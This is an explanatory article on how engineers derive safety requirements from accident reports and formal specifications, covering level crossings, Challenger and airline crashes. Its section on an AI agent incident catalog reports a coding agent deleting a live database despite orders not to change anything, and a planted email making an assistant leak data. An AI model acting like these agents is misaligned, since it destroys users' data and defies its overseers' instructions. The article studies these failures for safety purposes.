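# Deriving safety requirements from past failures, compared with formal specification

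## What a safety requirement is and two ways to arrive at one

A safety requirement is a statement of what must be true in the world to prevent a dangerous situation or keep it under control. Engineers write them for railways, aircraft, medical devices and most other machines that can hurt someone. They often start from accidents and near misses (events that could have done harm but did not), work out what rule would have prevented the failure, and apply that rule to the next design. They can also write a formal specification, which describes what the machine must do in a language with mathematically defined meaning, and then prove that the design meets it. Both methods are hard to apply to a system with no close predecessor.

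Deriving safety requirements from accidents is a much older practice than formal specification. In June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, the crew of a stalled excursion train uncoupled its rear carriages, which ran back down a hill into the train behind, and about eighty people died. By the end of August Parliament had passed an Act that let the Board of Trade compel railways to fit passenger trains with continuous automatic brakes, which would have held the uncoupled carriages.

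Formal methods date from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and then Tony Hoare worked out how to attach logical statements to the steps of a program and derive from them what the program will do. Most programmers continued to work without them, and Hoare later asked how software had become so reliable without proof. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) reports that he and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie credited better programming languages and compilers, defensive programming, inspection and testing with keeping out many dangerous practices.

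### A level crossing and its computer

The terms in this field are easily confused, so a small example helps define them. At a level crossing, where a railway crosses a road, a trackside computer controls barriers that close the road when a train comes.

A loss is an outcome the system must not cause, in this case a collision that kills or injures someone or wrecks a train. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions of its surroundings. For example, it is a hazard if the road is open when a train arrives. This leads to a collision if a car is on the rails, which is more likely at five in the afternoon than at three in the morning. Engineers try to prevent hazards because they can control the barriers but have very little control over the traffic.

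The safety requirement, R, might read: whenever a train is on the crossing, the barriers are down and nobody is between them. It doesn't mention a computer. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) insists that requirements are conditions on the environment, the part of the world in which people will see and judge the machine's effects. The crossing computer has no access to most of the environment. It receives a signal from a detector on the track and sends commands to the barrier motors. Jackson calls such events, which belong to both the machine and the environment, shared phenomena. A specification, S, states what the machine must do and is written only in terms of shared phenomena. To conclude from the motor commands that the crossing is empty, engineers also need claims about trains, motors and drivers. These claims are the domain assumptions, W.

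It is easy to start from a chosen solution instead of the safety requirement. The level crossing is a standard test problem for formal methods that deal with time. Furia, Rossi and colleagues complain in *Raising Formal Methods To The Requirements Level* that most published versions describe when the gate must close. People actually want to avoid collisions between cars and trains at reasonable cost. A bridge would do that, and on a quiet lane a traffic light might do it well enough. An engineer who starts from the gate has already made a safety decision without recording it in the document.

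### How W, S and R fit together

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked on the relation between the three from the early 1990s and set it out fully in 1997. In the notation used here it is

W, S ⊢ R

and it means that R can be derived from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. (Zave and Jackson write K for W.) Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their five conditions for finished requirements work. The customer has accepted R as everything that he or she wants from the project. Someone has checked each statement in W as true of the environment. S does not constrain the environment, mentions nothing outside the shared phenomena and does not refer to the future. There is a proof of R from W and S, and there is a proof that W and S do not contradict each other.

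With round, made-up figures the crossing looks like this. W contains four assumptions:

- A detector signals every train 900 metres before the crossing, and no train runs faster than 30 metres a second.
- The barriers are down within 8 seconds of the command to lower, and they stay down until a command to raise.
- Nobody passes a lowered barrier, and anyone still between the barriers when they come down is clear within 12 seconds.
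- The line carries one train at a time, and a second detector signals when the whole train has left the crossing.

S has two clauses. The computer sends the command to lower within 2 seconds of the first detector's signal, and it sends no command to raise before the second detector's signal.

After the signal, a train needs at least 900 / 30 = 30 seconds to reach the crossing. The road is closed and clear after at most 2 + 8 + 12 = 22 seconds, and it stays closed until the train has gone. So R holds, with 8 seconds to spare.

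If the railway buys faster trains that run at 45 metres a second, they arrive after 20 seconds, and the last car may still be there at 22. The program still satisfies S and the proof is still valid, but one of the proof's premises is now false, so R fails. R can also fail with the old trains if a long low-loader needs 25 seconds to get clear, since it may still be there until 2 + 8 + 25 = 35 seconds.

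S can be wrong while W is true. Suppose someone types 12 seconds instead of 2 in the first clause. The road is then clear after 32 seconds, but the train arrives after 30, even though the program still meets its specification. Anyone who tries to write out the proof will find this error, because 32 is more than 30. A proof can't reveal that trains are faster than W assumes. Furia and colleagues' formal work on a prototype system that warns of aircraft and vehicles straying onto runways did expose a disagreement between their requirements and an earlier specification.

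The gap can be small. Furia and colleagues also give the example of a car's speed alarm that relies on a speedometer that may be wrong by half a mile an hour. If the designer sets the alarm to sound when the speedometer reads above the legal limit, the car can go slightly over the limit without triggering it, and no program that follows the specification can prevent that. Lowering the threshold by half a mile an hour ensures that the alarm sounds whenever the car is over the limit, as required.

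The method fails without a proof that W and S are consistent. Suppose S requires the barriers to be down within 3 seconds, but W states that the motors need at least 5. As Jureta points out, anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the engineers could "prove" R from this pair without learning anything about the crossing. Barriers that never rise also satisfy R, so somebody must add a requirement that people can cross. Even then, Zave and Jackson's formula does not rank the specifications that satisfy it. A specification that closes the road for half a minute and one that closes it for ten minutes are equally good solutions unless a requirement distinguishes between them. Jureta argues that for systems that adjust their own behaviour while running, engineers need to compare specifications and choose the best, and that the formula does not cover this.

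### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a design or program meets its specification. Validation, which requires checking W, means showing that the requirement and the specification are the right ones for the world. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, also counts the step from W and S to R as verification, because once people have written all three precisely enough, the check no longer depends on anyone's opinion and a computer could conceivably do it. In practice, he adds, people usually do it by hand, if at all. He regards validation as inherently subjective because two people can disagree about whether drivers really clear the track in 12 seconds, or about what the requirement was in the first place.

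Jackson applies the same distinction to actual failures. He attributes those of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors, which fall under verification. In many other cases, the hardware worked and the software satisfied its specification, but the result was still a disaster because the engineers had misunderstood the requirement or relied on false assumptions about the environment.

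Some assumptions deserve more suspicion than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes three kinds. Domain properties hold by natural law, such as a train at 30 metres a second taking 30 seconds to cover 900 metres. Domain hypotheses only tend to be true, and the assumption that every vehicle gets clear in 12 seconds is at best one of these. Expectations concern behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as drivers stopping at a lowered barrier. Van Lamsweerde writes that fatal errors may come from "unrealistic assumptions used in correct derivations".

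Installing the machine can itself make W false. Jackson requires W to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and he names traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. If the new barriers stay down for a long time, local drivers may learn to weave round them. Moving the machine somewhere else is just as risky. In Easterbrook's example, a password-controlled door lock works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them, even though R and S are the same in both buildings. Most of what can go wrong unnoticed is in W, though Zave goes a little too far when she says the 1997 paper shows the environment to be "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

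### Reasoning from old cases

Engineers who derive safety requirements from accidents are reasoning from cases, a process for which artificial intelligence research has a fairly exact account. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what somebody learned from it. They divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of their examples, a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs notices the same combination of measurements building up, remembers a mistake he made the last time and avoids it.

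Suppose the railway wants to lay a second track at the crossing, so the assumption of one train at a time no longer holds. The safety engineer retrieves old reports from crossings that resemble this one in relevant ways, as Aamodt and Plaza's physician recalls a patient with the same symptoms. One report describes a collision in which the barriers rose behind one train and a car drove out in front of another coming the other way. She uses that collision as a precedent, a past failure that provides grounds for a requirement.

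Reuse means adapting the old lesson to the new case. The engineer writes that the barriers must stay down until both tracks are clear, and recalculates the detector distances because trains on the old line were slower. Revising means testing the proposed solution and repairing it if it fails. Aamodt and Plaza allow the test to be a real-world trial, an evaluation in a model or a teacher's judgement. A safety engineer shouldn't wait for a collision to show that her rule is wrong, so she relies on simulation, expert review and old accidents that she set aside while writing the rule. Finally, she retains the case by filing the rule and the reasons for it where the next engineer will look.

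This cycle does not fully fit safety work. A physician who reuses a case starts from an earlier treatment, but an accident report describes a failure, perhaps with an investigator's recommendation that nobody has yet tried. The analyst still has to infer what would have prevented the failure. Retrieval can also be difficult. Some systems that Aamodt and Plaza survey match cases on surface features, while others look for deeper similarities and need extensive general knowledge to explain why two cases match. Little of that knowledge exists for a new kind of machine. Typical case-based methods also stay within a single domain. Transferring a solution between domains is the subject of research on analogy, where the main difficulty is working out which parts of the old case correspond to which parts of the new one.

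A precedent seldom settles an argument by itself. Edwina Rissland's group built case-based systems for law that used precedents to produce arguments for both parties. An engineer who already wants a certain conclusion can usually find an old failure that supports it, even if the record of failures is unbiased.

### What formal specification adds

Gleirscher and colleagues define formal methods as describing a system and its environment in mathematically precise, unambiguous languages and analyzing those descriptions. For the crossing, an engineer would name variables for the detector signals and motor commands, write S as formulas about their values over time, and describe the controller as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Formal verification then shows that no run of the controller breaks S, either by proof or by searching every state the model can reach. The result covers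 every sequence of signals the model allows, including sequences that have never occurred on any railway, which no collection of accident reports can do. However, it applies only to the model, and the philosopher James Fetzer doubted that verifying a model of a program could give any knowledge of how dependable the running program is. Gleirscher and colleagues list his doubt among several unsettled disputes about the value of proofs.

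### How far the two methods compete

In terms of W, S and R, the two methods mostly do different jobs. Krause, Hesketh and Robertson (1997), in *Reliable and accountable system design*, observe that guides to formal languages begin with a specification and go on to proof and implementation, and are "agnostic" about how engineers find out what to specify. Past failures provide much of that information. They supply the content of R: after a second train has killed someone, people write down that the barriers must wait for a second train. They also expose false statements in W, such as the assumption that 12 seconds was long enough, which was wrong for a low-loader. Proof then shows that S is enough for R if W is true, and that the design keeps to S. Krause and colleagues expect experience in a field to become codes of practice that engineers can check a specification against, which would combine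 both methods in one process.

The two approaches overlap in the search for false assumptions. Van Lamsweerde describes a technique called obstacle analysis, in which an engineer supposes that an assumption is false and reasons back to what could make it so. In his example, an automatic handbrake releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. Negating that assumption leads to the air conditioning, which also raises the engine speed and would release the brake on a hot day. An engineer could have learned the same thing from a car that rolled away. Obstacle analysis doesn't require an accident, but somebody must already know that air conditioning raises the engine speed.

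Railways have more than a century of reports that show which domain assumptions about level crossings are false. A system with no close predecessor has no such reports yet, and a proof about that system takes the same unchecked assumptions as its premises.

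## Choosing which past failures to use

A railway engineer with a century of accident reports can't read them all. If she picks the ones that fit what she already believes, she has fixed her conclusion before analysing anything. She can guard against this by choosing cases according to a rule she writes down in advance, and by comparing the failures with ordinary days when nothing went wrong.

### Writing the rule before reading the reports

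An engineer should choose past failures according to what she wants to find out. One well-documented collision is enough to prove that a low-loader can get stuck between the barriers of a two-track level crossing. To find out whether long vehicles are in more danger than short ones, she also needs to know how many of each cross safely. To estimate how often collisions will happen, she needs figures for the total traffic.

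She then writes the inclusion rule. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (Amusuo, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviews 52 published studies of software defects and sets out an idealized procedure in which investigators define the scope before they collect any reports. For the crossing, the rule might cover every event in the past ten years, at any automatic two-track crossing on the national network, in which a person or vehicle was still between the barriers when a train was less than ten seconds away. This includes events that hurt nobody and doesn't depend on any judgement about the driver. A second engineer could apply the rule to the same archive and get the same list. If she finds only three events and widens the rule, she should record the change and her reason.

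A good rule for choosing failures can't correct for an archive that covers some kinds of software far more than others. Of the 52 studies, 49 examined no proprietary software, mainly because open-source projects publish their code and history. Only two studies dealt with embedded systems, such as the software in aircraft and vehicles, while 28 dealt with web or desktop programs.

The engineer must next decide what counts as a single case. Journalists write many reports about a dramatic event and few about a dull one, so counting reports gives extra weight to whatever attracted attention. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, worked with 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Those reports describe only 815 incidents. Editors match reports to incidents by hand,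 which is difficult when accounts of the same event differ. After a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, 54 Amazon workers received treatment according to one headline, and 24 went to hospital according to another. Someone who read only the headlines could record two accidents. To help the editors find the right match, Russo and colleagues built a program that ranks known incidents by similarity to a new report.

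The collection should also include near misses and uneventful operation. Johnson and McElroy, in *Supporting the Analysis of Human Error in National and International Incident Reporting*, note that near misses are frequent enough for statistical analysis, while accidents often are not. A study led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that US airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses (*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, 2016). The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) wants airlines to study ordinary flights as well. These happen all the time, and an airline that studies them may notice a slow change in everyday work before it leads to an accident.

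Finally, the engineer records what she left out and why. In one project that Amusuo and colleagues describe, a keyword search returned 1,010 code changes, and two people read them all and kept 204. Another team can check the 806 rejections only if the first team publishes them, and neither the kept nor the rejected changes include any relevant ones that the keywords missed. Only 11 of the 52 studies linked to their data, and three of those links no longer worked. Several authors analysed the data independently in only 19 studies, so for most of the others, readers can't tell how much the sorting depended on one person's judgement.

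### Why failures alone cannot show a cause

Suppose that 20 of a railway's 1,000 crossings failed last year, and that 18 of the 20 had barrier motors from the same manufacturer. Whether this is evidence against the motors depends on how common they are among the crossings that worked. If the manufacturer also supplied 90% of those, the 18 failures are no evidence against its motors. If it supplied only 30%, its motors are three times as common among the failures as among the successes.

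| Share of the 980 working crossings with this motor | Failures among crossings with it | Failures among crossings without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (882 crossings) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| 30% (294 crossings) | 18 of 312 (5.8%) | 2 of 688 (0.3%) |

In the second row, a crossing with the motor fails about twenty times as often as one without it. The 20 failure reports are the same in both rows, so the engineer can't tell from the reports alone which railway she is dealing with. She picked her cases by how they ended and then looked for what they had in common, a mistake statisticians call selection on the outcome.

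She doesn't have to inspect all 980 working crossings, since a random sample of a hundred would give her a fair estimate of how common the motor is. Even a clear difference could have another explanation. For example, the manufacturer may have sold mostly to coastal lines, where salt air corrodes every motor. To check this, she would compare coastal crossings with and without the motor.

Crew error is a real factor of this kind in aviation. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*. An investigator who finds such an error in the records of a crashed flight would also find one in about two out of three safe flights. Johnson and McElroy quote a statement from NASA's incident reporting system that more than two-thirds of aviation accidents and incidents have their roots in human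 error. The two figures count different things, so their similarity doesn't show that errors make no difference to safety. The first includes any error that might have been dangerous, and the second only errors that somebody judged to be a cause. A fair comparison needs one definition of error for both crashed and safe flights, preferably applied by people who don't know which flights crashed.

### The Challenger O-rings

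The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap between segments. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings or blown past them. None of those flights had ended in a loss, so a rule that admitted only accidents would have excluded them all.

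The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F. The introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, describes the evidence they had. An important part of it was a plot of the seven flights with O-ring damage in the boosters' field joints, which crews assemble at the launch site. The plot left out the flights without damage because the participants thought these carried no information about temperature. The coldest of the seven flights, at 53°F, had the most damaged rings. The warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the five in between had one each. The points formed a U, and the participants concluded that the record contained no evidence of a temperature effect.

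The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which William Rogers chaired, put those flights back.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Of the seven damaged flights, four were cold and three were warm, which is why the plot looked so harmless. All 17 undamaged flights were warm. If temperature were unrelated to damage, and any seven of the 24 flights were equally likely to be the damaged ones, the chance that all four cold flights would be among them would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because people chose the dividing line between cold and warm after seeing the data. The Commission still had good reason to say that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the connection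 between temperature and damage.

The table above uses the joint temperature, which engineers calculated with a thermal model. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed another of the Commission's counts, which uses the measured air temperature. In that count, four of 21 launches at 61°F or more had damage, as did every colder launch. Both counts show that damage was more common in colder launches, but an analyst who mixes joint and air temperatures will put some flights in the wrong group.

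Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley went on to estimate the risk. They used the 23 earlier launches with usable data, one fewer than the Commission's total, and fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

where p is the probability of damage and t is the temperature. The analyst chooses a and b to fit the flights as closely as possible, and a negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the air gets colder. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. From there they worked out the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically, and arrived at no less than 13% at 31°F. For a launch postponed until 60°F the figure was at least 2%.

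The 13% estimate calls for some caution. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape across 22 degrees with no flight data. The three statisticians also knew the outcome when they decided to study temperature. However, some of the engineers on the call had already suspected temperature, and they could have made a much stronger case for waiting if they had included the undamaged flights.

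*Representation and Misrepresentation* criticizes a popular account by Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, in which the engineers had the information they needed but failed to show it clearly. Drawing the plot of seven flights better would not have helped, because the points would still have formed a U. Cherry asks whether the participants would have read the plot correctly if the warmest flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. If so, the impression that temperature didn't matter depended on a single ring.

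NASA also had a faulty inclusion rule. According to the Commission, the reviews before each flight tracked only anomalies outside the range of earlier experience. Once a shuttle had returned with some erosion, similar erosion on the next flight fell within that range and was not tracked. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, although the analysis had predicted at most 0.090. NASA's booster project made this a formal launch constraint, which its manager then waived for six flights in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The managers had counted each near miss as a success and grew more confident as the successes accumulated.

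### Failures that disappear and failures that are rare

Managers who study successful companies make the opposite mistake from the people on the Challenger call, who had left out the successes. The managers leave out the failures. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that risky practices look better than they are because only the companies that survived can be observed.

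In a made-up example, a hundred bold companies each stake everything on one product. Half of them earn 14% a year, and the other half lose 10% and close. A hundred cautious companies all earn 2%. Both groups average 2%, so boldness did not improve the average return. But a researcher who arrives later finds 50 bold companies earning 14% and a hundred cautious ones earning 2%, and may well conclude that boldness raises returns.

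The same thing can happen with safety. An engineer who surveys only the railways still running will miss one that skipped inspections to save money and went bankrupt after a wreck, but she will include those that skipped inspections and were lucky. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell realized that people also need both qualities to fail spectacularly. He adds that people call the same decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. The engineer should therefore have someone describe the cases before learning how they ended, where the records allow it.

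Some failures are too rare for comparison to help much. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examine how organizations learn from very few past events. They see potential in interpreting these events closely. But an organization has to agree on what an event meant and also interpret it correctly, and they concede that the methods they observed guarantee neither.

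The shuttle programme is an example of both. After the flight at 53°F in January 1985, Thiokol studied that one launch at length and reported that the cold had made it more likely for gas to blow past the rings. Tests later that year confirmed that the rings' resilience depended on temperature. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to settle into the gap. From one flight and some laboratory work, the engineers had learned a mechanism that they could not get from the seven points on the plot. But this evidence did not bring everyone to agree. Thiokol's 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page by the time it reached NASA's top-level flight review, and that review's report did not mention temperature. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol sent NASA a fax stating that colder rings would take longer to seat and that the temperature data were inconclusive, and recommended launching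 on schedule.

Knowing the mechanism of a failure helps most when there is little other evidence, as with a new kind of machine that has failed once or twice. An engineer can test the mechanism in a laboratory without waiting for more accidents. But she can't learn from a close study of one failure how often the same mechanism operates without causing harm.

### What an incident catalog can show

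AI agents are programs that act through other software by running commands or sending messages. Their failures have a short history, but a growing number of catalogs record them. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) followed much of the procedure described above. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation from it. They kept 52 leads without such support in a separate file and excluded them from all statistics.

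A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. The researchers disclose that they work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and accept that this conflict of interest bears on which events they collected and how they classified them.

The registry distinguishes harm that happened to someone from harm that a researcher showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues count this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so it counts only as a demonstration.

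By this standard, harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. That share depends heavily on how the events became public, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are.

| How the event became public | Records | Harm realized |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
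| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures with no attacker usually become public because something broke. Researchers who practise responsible disclosure report a weakness so that the vendor can fix it, ideally before anyone exploits it. The overall 38% therefore combines 89% in the first two rows with 2% in the last two. If researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, with the same proportion of harm among them, the overall share would have dropped to 27%, even though the agents would have been no safer.

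The same effect can produce a convincing but unsupported argument for keeping humans in control. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with realized harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But most of the records on assistants are vulnerability disclosures, while more than half of those on fully autonomous systems are attacks in real use or safety failures. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole catalog to give every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need human approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these records can't establish that. Some groups are also tiny, with only two of the 336 records describing an attack in real use or a safety failure in a system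 that needed approval.

Kumar and colleagues do not estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble. People seldom report a safeguard that worked, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed. The results also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records, the share with realized harm is 24%, but it rises to 31% without the records from one independent security researcher's website and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

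The catalog is much better at exposing gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, has 1,054 cases, which pair each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has planted an instruction in the material that a tool returns. The catalog has 92 failures with no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands and agents that published material without being told to. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

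The figure of 92 records somewhat exaggerates the gap. According to the registry's tables, 44 of them concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, which nobody would expect InjecAgent to cover. In 38 of the other 48, a generative system itself acted, and 34 of those 38 caused real harm. These are still enough, since a single well-documented failure can show that a test suite has left something out. The records are sampled too unevenly to estimate failure rates, but that matters little for finding such omissions. It would matter if someone used the number of records to decide how many tests to write for each kind of failure, which Kumar and colleagues advise against.

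NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a far larger collection with the same limit. It has taken voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1975. According to Johnson and McElroy, it had received nearly half a million by about 2000 and was receiving more than 30,000 a year. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's own warning that the reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more frequent. An increase in reports may mean that more events occurred or that more pilots chose to report them.

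The collection can provide precedents, if the engineer can find them. Johnson and McElroy give the example of mode confusion, in which a crew misunderstands what the automatic flight controls are set to do. Pilots rarely use the term, so a search for it misses many of the relevant reports, and nobody knew how many of the half-million reports described the problem. The coded fields can also mislead. In one report that Johnson and McElroy reproduce, a controller had sent two aircraft to the same runway, and one pilot reported a collision between them on a taxiway, but the field for consequences reads "none". An engineer who filtered the database by consequences would miss that collision, so she should also read a random sample of the reports that her search excluded.

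## Turning an accident report into a requirement

An accident report describes a single accident, but the engineer needs a requirement for a machine that may not exist yet. She first reconstructs the events and works out which of them caused the loss. Then she picks a cause to design against, writes a requirement that applies to more than the machine in the report, and specifies how to check a design against it.

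The crash of Air Midwest flight 5481 is a good example because it had few physical causes. On 8 January 2003 the small airliner took off from Charlotte, North Carolina, pitched steeply upwards and crashed into a maintenance hangar. All 21 people on board died. *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases* (Holloway and Johnson, 2008) summarizes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

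### Reconstructing the events and finding the causes

The nose was already 20° up at 90 feet above the ground, although the crew were pushing hard to lower it. About nine seconds later it was 54° up. About four seconds after that, the aircraft was at 1,150 feet with its nose pointing down, and it had slowed to 31 knots, far too slow to fly. At this stage the engineer lists only what she can establish from the recorders and the wreckage. She records that the crew commanded nose down, but leaves judgements, such as that they reacted too late, for later.

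She then works backwards from the crash. Why-Because Analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed at Bielefeld University, relies on a test from the philosopher David Lewis: one event is a causal factor in another if the other would not have happened without it. The analyst starts with the event that did the harm, looks for its immediate causes, then for the causes of those, and draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For flight 5481 the graph would include these links:

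- The aircraft hit the hangar because the crew lost control of its pitch.
- They lost control because the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, could move only 7° in the nose-down direction, and because the centre of gravity was far behind the certified limit.
- The elevator had only about half the downward travel that the manufacturer specified because somebody had rigged its control system incorrectly.

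The NTSB concluded that the restricted elevator and the rearward centre of gravity together made the aircraft uncontrollable, but one of them may still fail Lewis's test. The rigging that restricted the elevator was a causal factor if the crew could have held the nose down with a fully working elevator, but not if the badly placed load would have made the aircraft uncontrollable anyway. The engineer needs a calculation or a simulator to find out.

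The test also gives the wrong answer when two failures are each sufficient to cause the accident. Suppose the train detector at a level crossing fails on the same afternoon that the barrier motor burns out, and a train hits a car. The collision would still have happened if only one of the two had been working. The test therefore counts neither failure as a cause, and the analyst has to ask what would have happened if neither had occurred.

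Why-Because Analysis adds a formal proof that the listed factors were enough to produce the effect, which helps expose missing factors. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer applied a very simple formalism to the official "probable cause" of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago and found an omission. The missing information was in the body of the report, but leaving it out of the summary affected the public discussion of the accident. An engineer who takes causes from the summary alone can omit a factor in the same way.

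Supporters call the method objective because different groups should reach more or less the same causal conclusions from the same facts. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, treats this as a claim that still needs testing, and develops ways to simplify two groups' graphs for comparison. The claim doesn't cover groups that interpret the list of facts differently, which is a large exception because investigators don't all collect the same facts.

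### How the accident model shapes the finding

Every investigator has an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the models behind eight investigation manuals. All the manuals used complex linear models, in which several causes combine to produce an accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organization and information. The causes investigators found reflected these assumptions and typically became the specific problems to fix. A factor the model leaves out is therefore unlikely to lead to a requirement.

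Investigators could work from the same recordings, apply Lewis's test correctly at every step, and still write different requirements because they use different models of how accidents happen. For flight 5481, an investigator who thinks of accidents as falling dominoes would trace the crash back to the rigging and recommend better inspections. One who thinks of them as failures that pass through holes in a series of defences would also ask why nobody noticed that the aircraft was tail-heavy, and why the crew could not tell that half their elevator travel was missing. One using systems-theoretic hazard analysis, which treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, would look at how the airline supervised its maintenance. The engineer can at least find out which model an investigator used and reread the report with another in mind.

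Some investigations end without finding a cause. The NTSB at first could not explain the crash of United flight 585 at Colorado Springs in 1991. Three years later USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh, and after almost five years of work the Board concluded that in both accidents the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. A report that gives no cause is still worth keeping, because it may become evidence when a similar accident happens.

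### Judging when the outcome is known

An accident usually looks more predictable afterwards than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect, now known as hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other groups read that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for most of them.

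| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by those told that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found that people rated every outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. When he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, their estimates were still too high. So an engineer can't remove this bias just by deciding to ignore the outcome.

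A requirement that people notice a problem and act sooner is useful only if they can do so, which is easy to misjudge in hindsight. After the crash of United flight 232, the NTSB tested what a crew could have done. In 1989 an engine on this DC-10 broke up over Iowa, and the debris disabled the hydraulic systems that moved all the flight controls. The crew steered towards Sioux City by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators programmed a simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft, and none of the qualified DC-10 pilots who flew it could control it precisely. The Board concluded that a safe landing was virtually impossible, so a requirement that crews land such an aircraft safely would have been useless. For flight 427 the Board likewise found that nobody could have expected the crew to diagnose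 the reversed rudder and invent a recovery in the time they had.

### Choosing the cause to design against

A graph may contain a dozen causes, and Lewis's test doesn't rank them. American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001 after its vertical stabilizer, the fixed part of the tail fin, broke off under about twice the load its certification allowed for in normal service. The NTSB attributed this to the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder movements after the aircraft met another jet's wake. It also named the very sensitive rudder controls and parts of the airline's training as contributing factors, and found that many pilots misunderstood how far the structure would protect them.

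The airline can change its training. The designer of a flight control system usually can't, but she can make the pedals less sensitive or limit how far the rudder moves at high speed. Either change would protect the aircraft even if a pilot has misunderstood his training. However, a strict limit might prevent rudder movement that another crew needs after an engine failure. A requirement drawn from one accident must therefore not conflict with earlier safety requirements.

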